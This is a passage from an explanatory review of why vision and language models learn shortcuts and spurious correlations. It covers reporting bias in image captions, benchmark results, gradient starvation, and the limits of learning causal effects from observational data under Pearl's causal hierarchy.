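To check this, they searched several training sets for keywords and then read 100 matches of each kind, discarding false matches such as "jeans under $25". In LAION, a set of about two billion captioned images from the web, they estimated that 0.1% of captions described a spatial relation, 0.1% a negation, 0.2% an order in time and 1.7% a count. The word "black" appears in 3.2%. The spatial estimate covers only four phrases ("on top of", "under", "left of" and "right of"), so the share with any spatial language is probably higher. This information is rare but not missing, since 0.1% of two billion is still about two million captions.

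Kamath and colleagues then adapted four existing benchmarks to test the same abilities. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models. The researchers estimate human accuracy at 100%.

| Task | Items | Chance | CLIP ViT-H/14 | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Molmo 7B-D | Qwen2-VL 7B | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How two objects are placed | 412 | 25 | 26.0 | 37.6 | 87.6 | 98.3 | 97.6 |
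| Which attribute an object lacks | 800 | 25 | 13.2 | 33.4 | 41.3 | 56.1 | 64.7 |
| How many objects, from 2 to 10 | 507 | 11 | 60.0 | 47.3 | 83.8 | 85.8 | 88.2 |
| Before or after an event | 200 | 50 | 59.0 | 72.5 | 80.5 | 84.0 | 97.0 |

The ten models with openly available training data were 54 points behind people on average. The six versions of CLIP were 64 points behind, while the other four, versions of LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo that write answers about an image, were 40 points behind. CLIP did worse than chance on negation because it ignored the word "not" and so chose attributes that the object did have.

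### Whether scale helps

Kamath and colleagues base the title's claim about scale on 32 versions of CLIP that differed in model size, amount of data and length of training. More computing power did not improve the spatial or temporal results, and the error rate on negation stayed near 87%. Counting improved, but so slowly that matching human performance would take several orders of magnitude more computing power. They conclude that scale alone cannot fix the problem, though they acknowledge that such trends may not hold at much larger scales.

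This is good evidence about CLIP but weaker evidence about models in general. CLIP learns to pick an image's caption out of a batch, and "cat" and "dog" are usually enough for that. As Kamath and colleagues point out, it can therefore ignore "left of" even when the caption includes it. So its failure to improve may come from the training objective as well as from the omissions. Scale did help LLaVA-1.5, one of the models that write answers. Its spatial score rose from 38% at 7 billion parameters to 62% at 13 billion, although its other scores barely improved or got worse.

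The models with closed or partly closed training data did much better. OpenAI's o1 was 13 points behind people on average, with most of the gap on negation. Qwen2-VL 7B was 19 points behind and LLaVA-1.5 7B was 52 points behind. Both have about 7 billion parameters, so size can't explain the difference between them, which probably comes from better data or training methods.

### Asking for what people omit

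Kamath and colleagues also tested whether instructions change what people write by having annotators caption the same 100 photographs under four sets of instructions. Under the instructions used for COCO, an older caption dataset, 8 captions described a spatial relation, 23 a count, 2 a negation and 2 an order in time. Under instructions that asked for all four, the numbers were 14, 39, 52 and 44. This is fairly direct evidence that people had been leaving out information they could put into words.

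The annotators mostly added only what the instructions asked for. When the instructions mentioned counts and positions but not time, they wrote at most one caption about time. Requiring at least 50 words roughly doubled the rate of spatial relations and counts but produced no negations and nothing about time. So whoever writes the instructions has to know in advance what is missing.

Kamath and colleagues lacked the resources to train a model from scratch on captions of this kind, so they trained LLaVA-1.5 13B further on 26,000 examples. Of these, 39% involved counting, the same share as in the captions their instructions had produced. The model's counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after training on the same amount of ordinary data. The gain is small. Because the counting examples came from an existing dataset, the experiment tests the effect of their proportion,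 not of the new captions themselves.

### Newer models

Models from late 2026 have closed most of the gap on simple questions like these. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, many of them about counting, positions in an image or things that never happened. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, while people got 91% right on the quarter of the questions they were given. The test is harder for models than everyday use because it includes only questions that at least one earlier model had failed.

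The questions come in groups of four close variants. The models did worse on the strictest score, which counts a group only if the model answers all four questions correctly on each of four tries. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, met this standard for 92% of groups, and the top five averaged 86%.

The remaining errors partly fit what reporting bias would predict. Misjudged positions, directions or paths in an image made up 31% of wrong answers, and miscounts another 23%. Models also tended to do worst on the kinds of question that people found easiest, and people leave out of captions what is easy to see. But many of the errors look more like errors of perception than missing concepts. More than half of the counting errors were near misses, and in 16% of the failures that Kelly and colleagues examined, something partly hid the object. Letting models reason for longer raised the strict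 score by only 2 points on counting objects, but by 20 points on questions about things that did not happen or do not exist.

These results show that models can acquire such abilities despite the omissions in captions, but they do not show that scale was the reason. Developers have changed model size, data and later training stages together, and they rarely publish what the data contain. Some of the improvement may come from data they collected or generated to fill exactly these gaps. To isolate the effect of scale, someone would have to train much larger models on uncurated captions, with an objective that rewards every word, and no such experiment appears to have been published.

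## Why prediction training rewards superficial correlations

Suppose a model has to fill a gap in a caption with either "cow" or "camel", and each is right half the time. With nothing else to go on, the best prediction gives each word a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of −log 0.5 = 0.693 nats (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural). Now suppose the caption also mentions grass or sand, and that this cue agrees with the animal 90% of the time. A model that gives the indicated animal a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of

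−0.9 log 0.9 − 0.1 log 0.1 = 0.325 nats

The 0.368-nat reduction in loss depends only on how often the cue and the answer agree. It would be the same if the cue caused the answer, if a confounder linked them, or if the link came from how items got into the corpus or what writers left out. The source of the correlation affects the loss only when conditions change. If the cue later agrees with the answer 10% of the time, the same predictions have a loss of 2.08 nats, three times that of a model that ignores the cue.

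### When an ideal predictor keeps the cue

The input usually contains better evidence too, such as a description of the animal. Write Y for the answer and C for the causal features, the parts of the input that reflect the mechanism. A model that already makes the best use of C gains from the cue only if this quantity, the conditional mutual information, is above zero:

I(Y; cue | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, cue)

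The lowest average loss that any model can reach is H(Y | C) when it predicts Y from C alone, and H(Y | C, cue) when it also uses the cue.

In the toy model of rain and wet streets, if the text does not mention the weather, knowing whether umbrellas are up lowers the loss from 0.659 to 0.431 nats when predicting whether the street is wet. If the text mentions whether it rained, the umbrellas are a redundant cue and do not lower the loss, because they depend only on the rain.

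Suppose instead that the causal features are unreliable. In a set of blurry photographs, the animal's shape indicates the right answer 75% of the time and the background 90%, with independent errors. Predicting from shape alone gives a loss of 0.562 nats, and adding the background lowers it to 0.277. An ideal predictor's best guess always follows the background, even when the shape disagrees. If the backgrounds later indicated the right animal only 10% of the time, this predictor would be right 10% of the time, while a model that used only shape would still be right 75% of the time.

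*The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) describes a model trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from American hospitals. The model learned to use a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. Technicians at different hospitals put the token in slightly different places, so its position helped the model predict how common pneumonia was at each hospital. That information is useful when the lungs alone don't settle the diagnosis, but it would be misleading at a hospital where technicians place the token differently.

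Relying on a non-causal correlation is not always a mistake. Bell and Wang point out that the tides and the brightness of the night reliably predict each other because both depend on the phase of the moon.

Redundant and informative cues need different remedies. A model that relies on a redundant cue instead of C usually has a higher loss than necessary, so better optimisation or more data of the same kind should help. A model that relies on an informative cue may already have reached the minimum loss. More data of the same kind then makes its estimate of the correlation more precise, and testing on held-out items from the same corpus won't expose the problem, because the cue works there too.

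When a cue always agrees with the answer, the cue and C are each redundant given the other. The loss then favours neither, so what the model learns depends on how training proceeds.

### How the amount of data changes the preferred rule

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a theory of when a network switches between such rules. They treat it as a compressor that looks for the shortest total description of its training data. The cost of a rule is

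L + N × D

where L is the number of bits it takes to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples and D is the rule's excess risk in bits per example. Simple rules have a low L and accurate ones a low D, so accuracy matters more as N grows. The following costs are invented:

| Rule | L | D | Cheapest when N is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 100 | 0.32 | below 10,000 |
| Animal's shape | 3,100 | 0.02 | 10,000 to 1 million |
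| Shape and photographer's watermark | 23,100 | 0 | above 1 million |

Suppose a rule that identifies cows by shape takes 3,000 more bits to describe than one that uses the background, but saves 0.3 bits per example when encoding the data. The shape rule then gives a shorter total description once there are more than 10,000 examples. Beyond a million examples, memorising which photographers prefer cows shortens the total further. More data therefore first removes the background shortcut and later introduces one based on the photographer.

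To test the theory, Marty and colleagues trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digit's colour tended to match the answer. Each image also had a small watermark that helped to predict the answer, but only for a network that had memorised the watermark patterns. The researchers varied the size of the training set and recorded the sizes at which the networks switched from using colour to using shape, or from shape to watermark. These sizes had a correlation of 0.976 with the predicted ones. The networks switched to shape with less data when the colours were less reliable, and needed more data to switch from shape to watermark when there were more watermark patterns.

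However, the predictions relied on more than the images. To estimate L, Marty and colleagues trained networks on data in which only one feature was informative and measured how quickly they learned it. The result therefore shows that how quickly a network learns each feature separately predicts which one it will use when they compete. The networks also shifted gradually where the theory predicts a jump, and they were trained with labels rather than by self-supervision.

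If the theory carries over to language models, they could still learn simple shortcuts on rare subjects despite their enormous corpora, because N counts only the examples relevant to a particular rule, and a rare subject may have few of them. Marty and colleagues also suggest that pretraining could help. A network that has already learned complex features from varied data needs fewer extra bits to use them, so it could switch away from simple shortcuts sooner when trained on a new task.

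### Why redundant cues win anyway

One reason is that networks tend to learn simple regularities first. *Position* (2026) reviews the evidence. Image classifiers first learn differences between the average images of each class, then how pairs of pixels vary together, and only later more complex patterns. Language models first learn how common each word is, and early in training they develop a component that predicts each word from the one before it. The paper cautions that networks may actually be learning frequent patterns first, and that frequent patterns in nature or in datasets may happen to be simple.

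In some tests, networks have kept relying on what they learned first. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which Shah and colleagues joined pairs of images, so that every example in one class was a handwritten 0 next to a car and every example in the other was a handwritten 1 next to a truck. Either half was enough to identify the class, but the networks relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the vehicle did not change their answers. Larger networks, regularisation (penalties on complex solutions) and averaging over several networks made no difference. The 2026 paper revisits the task and reports that if the strongest components of what networks learn are treated as their features, those features do respond to the vehicles. A network may therefore contain information that does not affect its answers.

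A second reason is that learning a superficial cue early weakens the signal for learning other features. With the cross-entropy loss, the push from each example is proportional to the probability the model gives to the wrong answer. Suppose there are two possible answers, a causal feature is always right, and a cue is right 90% of the time. At the start, each answer has probability 0.5, so the average push towards the causal feature is 0.5. Once the model has fully learned the cue, it gives the cue's answer probability 0.9, and the average push falls to 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. For a cue that is right 99% of the time, it falls to 0.02.

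*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect "gradient starvation", in a setting where frequent features slow the learning of rare ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with two classes of points on a plane. Separating them well takes a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. When the researchers shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes, the network used almost only the horizontal coordinate. Its boundary ran very close to the data, though its training loss was nearly zero. Training for longer or changing the optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

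Their main theorem concerns two features whose learning is linked, with strengths s₁ > s₂. If z₂ is the trained network's response to the weaker feature, then

dz₂ / d(s₁²) < 0

so making the strong feature stronger reduces the response to the weak one. The proof assumes two classes and a network so wide that its output is approximately a linear function of its parameters. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem does not explicitly show gradients shrinking over the course of training. It describes where training ends up. Pezeshki and colleagues also propose a remedy, which is to penalise large outputs instead of large parameters. In their equations this removes the link between the features, and in the example with the points it restored the curved boundary.

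Long training often doesn't fix the problem, even though the push towards the causal feature in the arithmetic above shrinks without ever reaching zero. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) studies why, using simple linear classifiers and tasks where the causal feature is always right. Training pushes such a classifier towards the boundary that leaves the widest gap, or margin, between the two classes. In the simplest version of the task, that boundary ignores the cue.

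Nagarajan and colleagues found two ways in which the classifier can still end up using the superficial cue. The "geometric" one arises because real examples vary, so fitting all of them by their causal features requires large weights. A classifier can get a wider margin by sorting most examples with the cue and using its remaining capacity to fit the exceptions. The "statistical" one arises because gradient descent is slow. Even when the widest-margin boundary ignores the cue, gradient descent approaches that boundary so slowly that a classifier trained for any realistic length of time still gives the cue some weight. They also prove that without these two effects, classifiers of this kind do not rely on the cue in such tasks.

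*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) describes a classifier that used a shortcut wherever it worked and memorised the exceptions, although a perfect causal feature was available. Its training loss was around 10⁻⁹, so a low training loss does not show that a model has stopped using a shortcut it does not need. New examples where the shortcut fails can reveal the problem, because the classifier has not memorised them. Large language models are probably less able to memorise exceptions in this way, because they see most of their training text only a few times.

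The preference for simple features also depends on the optimiser. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares ordinary gradient descent with an idealised version of Muon, a newer optimiser, on simplified networks. Gradient descent learns the components of the solution one at a time, and a component a tenth as strong takes about ten times as long. The idealised Muon learns them all at the same speed, so it finishes the weak ones first. But removing the preference for simple features may not reduce shortcuts, since the paper also cites evidence that faster learning can make a model rely more on spurious features.

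### Shortcuts in contrastive learning

In contrastive training, a model can match two altered copies of an item using any feature they share. If it has to find the match among 256 images, guessing gives a loss of log 256, or 5.55 nats. Two pieces cut from one photograph usually have similar colours, and if colour narrows the choice to four equally likely candidates, the loss falls to log 4, or 1.39. The model achieves three quarters of the possible reduction in loss without recognising any object. CLIP can take the same kind of shortcut by ignoring "left of" in a caption.

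Developers remove such cues through augmentation, the random changes that produce the copies. If they distort the colours of each copy independently, the model can no longer match the copies by colour and has to use other features. Developers still have to choose which cues to remove, and they can't tell from the loss whether a feature is a shortcut. An encoding that drops colour may be better for recognising animals, but it can't separate a green banana from a yellow one.

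The way photographs are composed also affects what the model learns. Photographers tend to centre one object, so two pieces of a photograph often show parts of the same thing, and matching them teaches the model what belongs to a dog or a chair. In a photograph of a busy street, one piece may show a bus and the other a shop front. Training then pulls the encodings of buses and shop fronts together because they occur together. The same happens with a cow and its pasture if one piece is mostly animal and the other mostly grass. The objective rewards encoding whatever survives the alterations, and proving that this is the content rather than the setting requires further assumptions.

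*Evaluating and Improving Robustness of Self-Supervised Representations to Spurious Correlations* reports that resampling the dataset to rebalance it during self-supervised training did not consistently remove spurious information from the encodings. This information was concentrated in the later layers of the networks. Pruning or resetting those layers during training gave better results than the standard method on three datasets, without labels showing which examples followed the shortcut. This is encouraging, but the approach depends on where networks store spurious information, which may vary by architecture.

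### Grammar as a cue

Text also contains shortcuts. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models associate a subject with the grammar of the sentences about it. They further trained versions of OLMo-2, an open language model, on facts from Wikipedia, giving each kind of fact its own sequence of parts of speech. For example, facts about countries always followed one pattern and facts about genres another.

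Afterwards, the version with 13 billion parameters completed 94% of the facts correctly in their usual grammatical pattern, but only 40% in a pattern that belonged to another kind of fact. Replacing key words with their antonyms in the usual pattern lowered accuracy only to 93%. The smallest version, with 1 billion parameters, dropped from 93% to 42% when the pattern changed, so the larger model was no more robust. But when Shaib and colleagues filled the pattern with random words, the largest model's accuracy fell to 13%, so grammar alone was not enough.

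Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in finished models, using prompts from a public collection of instructions. When words in the prompts for a tweet sentiment task were replaced with synonyms, GPT-4o was right 69% of the time on "in-domain" prompts and 36% of the time on "cross-domain" ones. A prompt counted as in-domain if the model had answered the original wording correctly and as cross-domain if it had not, so some gap is to be expected whatever the cause. The researchers also do not know whether GPT-4o trained on this collection. Both experiments rely on data from later training stages, so they do not show that self-supervised pretraining produces such shortcuts.

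### Order of mention as a sign of causation

Writers tend to mention causes before effects. Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, measured this tendency in the Pile, a public training corpus. When both events in a familiar causal pair, such as smoking and cancer, appeared within 50 characters of each other, the cause came first 60.77% of the time. If a model had to guess which of two events was the cause, this cue alone would lower its loss by about 0.023 nats. The reduction is small, but it's available wherever a text mentions both events.

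Joshi and colleagues then tested whether a model can infer causes that no text has stated. They generated a graph of 100 fictional events, with arrows from causes to effects. From this graph they produced 40,000 short texts that described when and where the events happened, or what would have happened without one of them, but never stated that one event caused another. They further trained Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, on these texts. They then compared the probabilities it gave to the statements that X causes Y, that Y causes X, and that neither causes the other. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

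The table shows how often the version with 7 billion parameters picked the true cause after training on texts about time. Both kinds of training sentence state the same fact.

| Training sentences | Test with cause first ("X causes Y") | Test with effect first ("Y is caused by X") |
|---|---|---|
| Cause first ("X preceded Y") | 92.59% | 1.85% |
| Effect first ("Y followed X") | 0% | 100% |

The model did well only when the order of mention matched the training sentences. The score was based on the probability of the last event number given the rest of the sentence, so a model that had learned only which numbers tend to follow others would produce the same pattern. Joshi and colleagues got almost the same results when they replaced the causal statements with vague ones such as "X is related to Y", which supports this explanation. Versions with 13 and 70 billion parameters had the same problem.

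The models relied much less on order when at least 10% of the training sentences used the opposite order. With the order fully randomised, the 7-billion-parameter model correctly inferred from "X preceded Y" that Y did not cause X in 76.85% of cases (chance is 50%). When told that two events happened in different places, it correctly inferred that neither caused the other in 84.5% of cases (chance is 33.3%).

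However, randomising the order exposed another error, the post hoc fallacy of concluding that X caused Y because X came first. Models of all three sizes made this error more often than chance, and larger models made it more often. The pairs in this test were causes and effects, so the answer was true, but the training texts gave too little evidence for it. When Joshi and colleagues added explicit statements about some of the causal links, the model usually answered that the other pairs had no link, which removed the fallacy but did not help the model find the causes.

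After training on counterfactuals, the model identified the cause only 28.70% of the time, which is below chance. Counterfactuals should have been more informative, since "without X, Y would not have happened" nearly amounts to saying that X caused Y. Larger models got better at recognising when there was no causal link, but not at recognising when there was one. The wording may have contributed to this, since some training texts said that an event had no other causes and would still have happened without the one named, which is hard for anyone to interpret.

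Joshi and colleagues concluded that language models may not infer much causal knowledge beyond what their training data state. That conclusion is fair for the models in this experiment, but the experiment used fictional events with numbers for names, which removed most of the context that real text provides. Nobody seems to have published the same training experiment on a model from 2025 or 2026.

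The closest later tests put the text in the prompt instead. *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* (Yamin, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) used about 2,500 stories that language models had written around chains of causes. The stories stated each causal link, for example by saying that a wine tasting made a fundraiser possible, so the order of events wasn't needed to identify the causes. GPT-4o still did much worse when effects were mentioned before their causes, often taking the event mentioned earlier as the cause. Asking it to reason step by step did not fix this.

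But when Yamin and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write out the whole causal graph and took the answers from that graph, it did as well on the reversed stories as on the others. The gain disappeared when they gave the model both the story and the graph it had written. GPT-4o could therefore extract the right structure and still use the shortcut when answering. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) also reports that some models did significantly worse when the effect came before the cause, especially when the text only implied the causal link.

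Some models from 2026 still show a related weakness. In *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026) gave models 360 stories, each with a list of its events, and asked how each pair of events was related in time. When both the story and the list put the later event first, GPT-6-Luna's accuracy was 71%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was right on 74% of the pairs it answered, compared with 91% to 92% for DeepSeek otherwise. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was right less than 40% of the time when the list put the later event first, regardless of the order in the story.

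In a regression that controlled for the distance between sentences, the combined effect of the two orders was significant for DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen but not for GPT-6-Luna. The test concerns time rather than causes. GPT-6-Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite are also not the strongest models that OpenAI and Google offer.

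## What observation leaves undetermined and what robustness requires

Better data and training can remove many of the errors covered so far. But even a perfect fit to a perfectly representative corpus can leave the causes undetermined, as in the example of rain and umbrellas.

For example, two neighbours own dogs called Rex and Fido, and one of them logs every evening whether each dog barked. Each dog barks on half of all evenings, and on 80% of evenings they agree, meaning that both bark or neither does. At least three explanations fit the log:

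- Rex barks at random, and Fido does the same as Rex with probability 0.8.
- Fido barks at random, and Rex does the same as Fido with probability 0.8.
- A fox visits at random on half of all evenings. Each dog barks if the fox is there and stays quiet if it isn't, but makes a mistake with probability 0.113, independently of the other dog. They then agree with probability 0.887² + 0.113², which is about 0.8.

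A model that fits the log has an average loss of 0.693 nats on the first dog in each entry and 0.500 nats on the second. These losses are the same for all three explanations, whichever dog the log lists first. Now suppose the neighbour makes Rex bark. This is the intervention do(X = 1), where X = 1 means that Rex barks and Y = 1 means that Fido barks.

| Explanation | Chance that Fido barks on evenings when Rex barks | Chance that Fido barks if the neighbour makes Rex bark |
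|---|---|---|
| Rex sets off Fido | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Fido sets off Rex | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| A fox sets off both | 0.8 | 0.5 |

A cleverer analysis of the log would not help. Thomas (2025) points out in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I* that a procedure using only the observed probabilities gets the same input in all three cases, so to be right in each it would have to return two different numbers for one input. Thomas aims this argument at the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal that different models' encodings become more alike as the models grow, because they approach a shared statistical model of reality. The argument is compatible with this convergence, but every model could converge on the 80% agreement between the dogs without any of them representing the effect of making Rex bark.

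The log does limit the chance that Fido barks under do(X = 1) to between 0.4 and 0.9. On half of all evenings Rex barks anyway, so making him bark changes nothing, and Fido barks on four fifths of those evenings (0.4 of the total). For the other half, the log doesn't show what Fido would have done if Rex had barked. Fido might have barked on none of those evenings or all of them, which adds between 0 and 0.5. Explanations that combine a fox with an influence of Rex on Fido can produce any value in this range, and a longer log would not narrow it.

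### Pearl's three levels

The three levels of causal question mentioned earlier come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, describes them roughly as follows:

- Association, P(y | x): what does a symptom tell a doctor about a disease?
- Intervention, P(y | do(x)): if I take an aspirin, will my headache go away?
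- Counterfactual, P(yₓ | x′, y′): I took an aspirin and my headache went away, but would it have gone away without the aspirin?

Answering a question requires information from its own level or a higher one. A shop cannot work out from its sales records alone what would happen if it doubled a price, because past price rises were made for reasons that may also have affected demand. Pearl argues that any system that optimises some property of the observed data, without reference to anything outside the data, stays at the level of association, whatever its training objective. That would cover next-token prediction, masked prediction and contrastive learning.

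Similarly, experiments don't settle every counterfactual question. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) notes that interventional questions are usually about the future, while counterfactual ones are about how a past event could have gone differently. Suppose that in a large randomised trial half of the patients recover with a drug and half recover without it. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure every patient who would have stayed ill without it and prevent everyone else from recovering. The trial gives the same results in both cases. But a patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it in the first case and stayed ill without it in the second. Repeating the trial doesn't help, because nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient.

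### What "almost all" means

In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) prove that for almost every structural causal model, some other model matches it on all questions at a lower level of the causal hierarchy but gives different answers at a higher one. This result, the causal hierarchy theorem, implies that perfect knowledge of what occurs together almost never determines the effects of all interventions, and that perfect knowledge of those effects almost never determines all counterfactuals.

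"Almost every" is a technical term meaning that the exceptions have measure zero, like the points on a line drawn across a dartboard. A dart can land exactly on the line, but it does so with probability zero. Likewise, a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over the possible models has probability zero of being an exception.

The drug trial is an exception if every patient recovers with the drug and none recovers without it. The drug must then have cured each patient who recovered, so the trial settles the counterfactual. If the recovery rates are instead 99.9% and 0.1%, the trial doesn't settle it, because the share of patients whom the drug cures could be anywhere from 99.8% to 99.9%. The theorem establishes that more than one answer remains, but the answers can be as close together as these.

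Observation leaves the effect undetermined even when the true causes are simple. Suppose Rex really does set off Fido and there is no fox. The log is still compatible with a fox, so it doesn't determine Rex's effect on Fido. Knowing that there is no fox would settle the question, but that knowledge has to come from outside the log.

### Neural networks and causal diagrams

*The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) shows why even a neural network large enough to approximate any function may be unable to learn a causal model from data which that model generated. The paper defines a neural causal model as a structural causal model whose functions are neural networks and whose outside influences are random numbers. Two variables can share a random number, which then acts as a hidden confounder.

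"The Causal-Neural Connection" proves that for any structural causal model over variables with finitely many values, some neural causal model gives the same answers about observations, interventions and counterfactuals. But the causal hierarchy theorem also holds for these networks, so other parameter settings fit the observations equally well and give different answers about interventions. Training on observations can lead to any of these settings, because the loss doesn't distinguish the correct one from the others.

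The usual remedy is to assume a causal diagram, which shows which variables may directly affect which others and which pairs may share a hidden cause. Xia and colleagues build the diagram into the network by letting each variable's function see only its permitted causes. They then train two versions that both fit the data, one that makes the effect of interest as large as possible and one that makes it as small as possible. If the two versions agree, the diagram and the data together identify the effect. With perfect training, this procedure would give the following results for the dogs:

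| Assumed diagram | Lowest chance that Fido barks under do(X = 1) | Highest chance |
|---|---|---|
| Rex may affect Fido, and something hidden may affect both | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Rex may affect Fido, and nothing hidden affects both | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Rex does not affect Fido | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Knowing the direction of influence is therefore not enough if there may be a hidden confounder. Xia and colleagues prove that, with perfect training and unlimited data, their procedure finds exactly the effects that standard causal reasoning can identify from the same diagram. In practice the two versions never agree exactly, so someone has to choose how small a gap counts as agreement.

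### Assumptions that restore an answer

If the diagram is known and no two variables share a hidden cause, observations determine the effect of every intervention. Often a weaker assumption is enough for one particular effect. When a recorded variable Z accounts for all the confounding between X and Y, Pearl gives the formula

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z)

with the sum running over the values of Z. In the earlier example of a drug that looked harmful overall but helped both men and women, Z is the patient's sex. If half of the patients are women, the formula gives a recovery rate of (0.93 + 0.73)/2 = 83% with the drug and (0.87 + 0.69)/2 = 78% without it. The raw rates were exactly the other way round.

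The data cannot confirm that this correction is right. Pearl points out that a diagram with arrows between all three variables is compatible with any pattern in the data, so the estimate depends entirely on the assumption that nothing else confounds the relation.

Some effects are identifiable even when nobody has recorded the confounder. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) extends one such case. The basic criterion applies when X affects Y only through a recorded intermediate variable, and the hidden confounder does not affect that variable directly. An analyst can then measure the effect of X on the intermediate variable and the effect of the intermediate variable on Y, and combine them. Such methods matter where experiments would be unethical, as in the paper's example of the effect of stress during pregnancy on the fetus. Assumptions about the form of the equations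 can also help, for instance by revealing the direction of an arrow when the probabilities alone do not determine it.

Even a correct diagram may not be enough if some combinations of values never occur. A network trained only on red cows and blue camels has no data on blue cows, however many examples it sees. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick et al., 2026) gives a lower bound on the resulting error. If two models that fit the data disagree on a share d of the permitted interventions, then any learner restricted to such data has, in the worst case, an expected error rate of at least d/2 on those interventions. More data of the same kind does not lower this bound if the missing combinations never occur.

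In Khanzadeh and colleagues' experiment, each image showed three handwritten digits whose ink colour tracked the size of the digit. Networks trained on 60,000 images made no errors on held-out images. But when the researchers edited a single digit, the networks disagreed with shape-based labels 26% of the time, as often as colour-based labels did. These networks were image classifiers trained with labels, so the result illustrates the theorem but does not measure self-supervised models. The researchers could distinguish the possible explanations of a network with an average of 13.6 edits per image, but this is guaranteed to work only if the true explanation is among the candidates.

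### Abstract variables have the same problem

Xia and Bareinboim (2024) argue in *Neural Causal Abstractions* that replacing millions of pixels with a few meaningful variables does not close the gap between observation and causation. They informally state a version of the causal hierarchy theorem for abstractions, under which a high-level model that matches the low-level world on observations will almost never match it on all interventions.

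They illustrate this with an invented cancer drug that patients take in two doses. The drug works only for wealthy patients, who have better nutrition and medical care. Wealthy patients are also much more likely to take both doses (64% versus 4%). About 85% of the patients who take both doses recover, because nearly all of them are wealthy. If everyone took both doses, only 50% would recover.

Suppose a researcher now merges the two doses into one variable, "completed treatment", and leaves out wealth as a detail. A simple model with an arrow from treatment to recovery can reproduce every observed frequency of these two variables. It also predicts that 85% of patients would recover if everyone completed the treatment.

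Some abstractions are unsuitable for causal questions no matter what model uses them. In another example from Xia and Bareinboim, LDL cholesterol raises the risk of heart disease and HDL cholesterol lowers it. People with only high LDL have a 90% risk, and people with only high HDL have a 10% risk, but both groups have the same total cholesterol. No model that uses only the total can give both risks. LDL minus HDL works in this example, because any two states with the same difference carry the same risk. In general, low-level states may share a high-level value only if they have the same effects on the other high-level variables.

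A suitable abstraction makes the missing causal assumptions easier to supply. Someone may know how the objects in an image affect one another, even though nobody could draw a diagram of how each pixel affects every other. Xia and Bareinboim show that a diagram over groups of low-level variables can play the same role as a full diagram. However, someone must first know which variables to group together, or the model must learn the grouping.

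### What a robust agent must have learned

These results concern what a learner can conclude from data. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, instead ask what an agent must have learned, given how well it performs. An agent here is any system that makes a decision to achieve a high score, including a classifier choosing a label. Its regret is how far its expected score falls below the best possible one.

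Richens and Everitt consider agents that keep their regret low when conditions change. Each change, or distributional shift, is an intervention on the environment, such as fixing a variable, adding a constant to it or choosing at random among several such interventions. The agent knows which shift has occurred but gets no further training. They compare this to a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment and has to work out how it affects diseases and symptoms without first experimenting on the patients.

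They prove that for almost all environments, the decisions of an agent with zero regret under all such shifts determine the causal diagram and all its probabilities, for every variable that directly or indirectly affects the score. The proof makes two main assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not change the environment variables that affect its score. This holds for most prediction tasks but not for a robot moving through a room.
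- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves. Otherwise an agent could always do the same thing and would not need to know anything.

The proof works by finding where the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent earns one point for guessing correctly whether Fido will bark. With probability q the neighbour makes Rex bark, and otherwise the neighbour keeps Fido quiet. The agent knows q but not which of these happened. If p is the chance that Fido barks under do(X = 1), he barks with probability qp, so an optimal agent guesses "quiet" when qp is below 0.5 and "barks" when it is above. An observer who varies q and sees the agent switch at q = 0.625 can calculate that p = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. If Rex has no effect on Fido, p is 0.5 and guessing "barks" is never better than guessing "quiet".

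The same method gives the chance that Fido barks when the neighbour keeps Rex quiet. If the two chances differ, Rex affects Fido. We could find out whether Fido affects Rex only if the score also depended on Rex. In larger environments, Richens and Everitt find a variable's direct causes by fixing all the other variables and checking which of them change its probabilities when set to different values.

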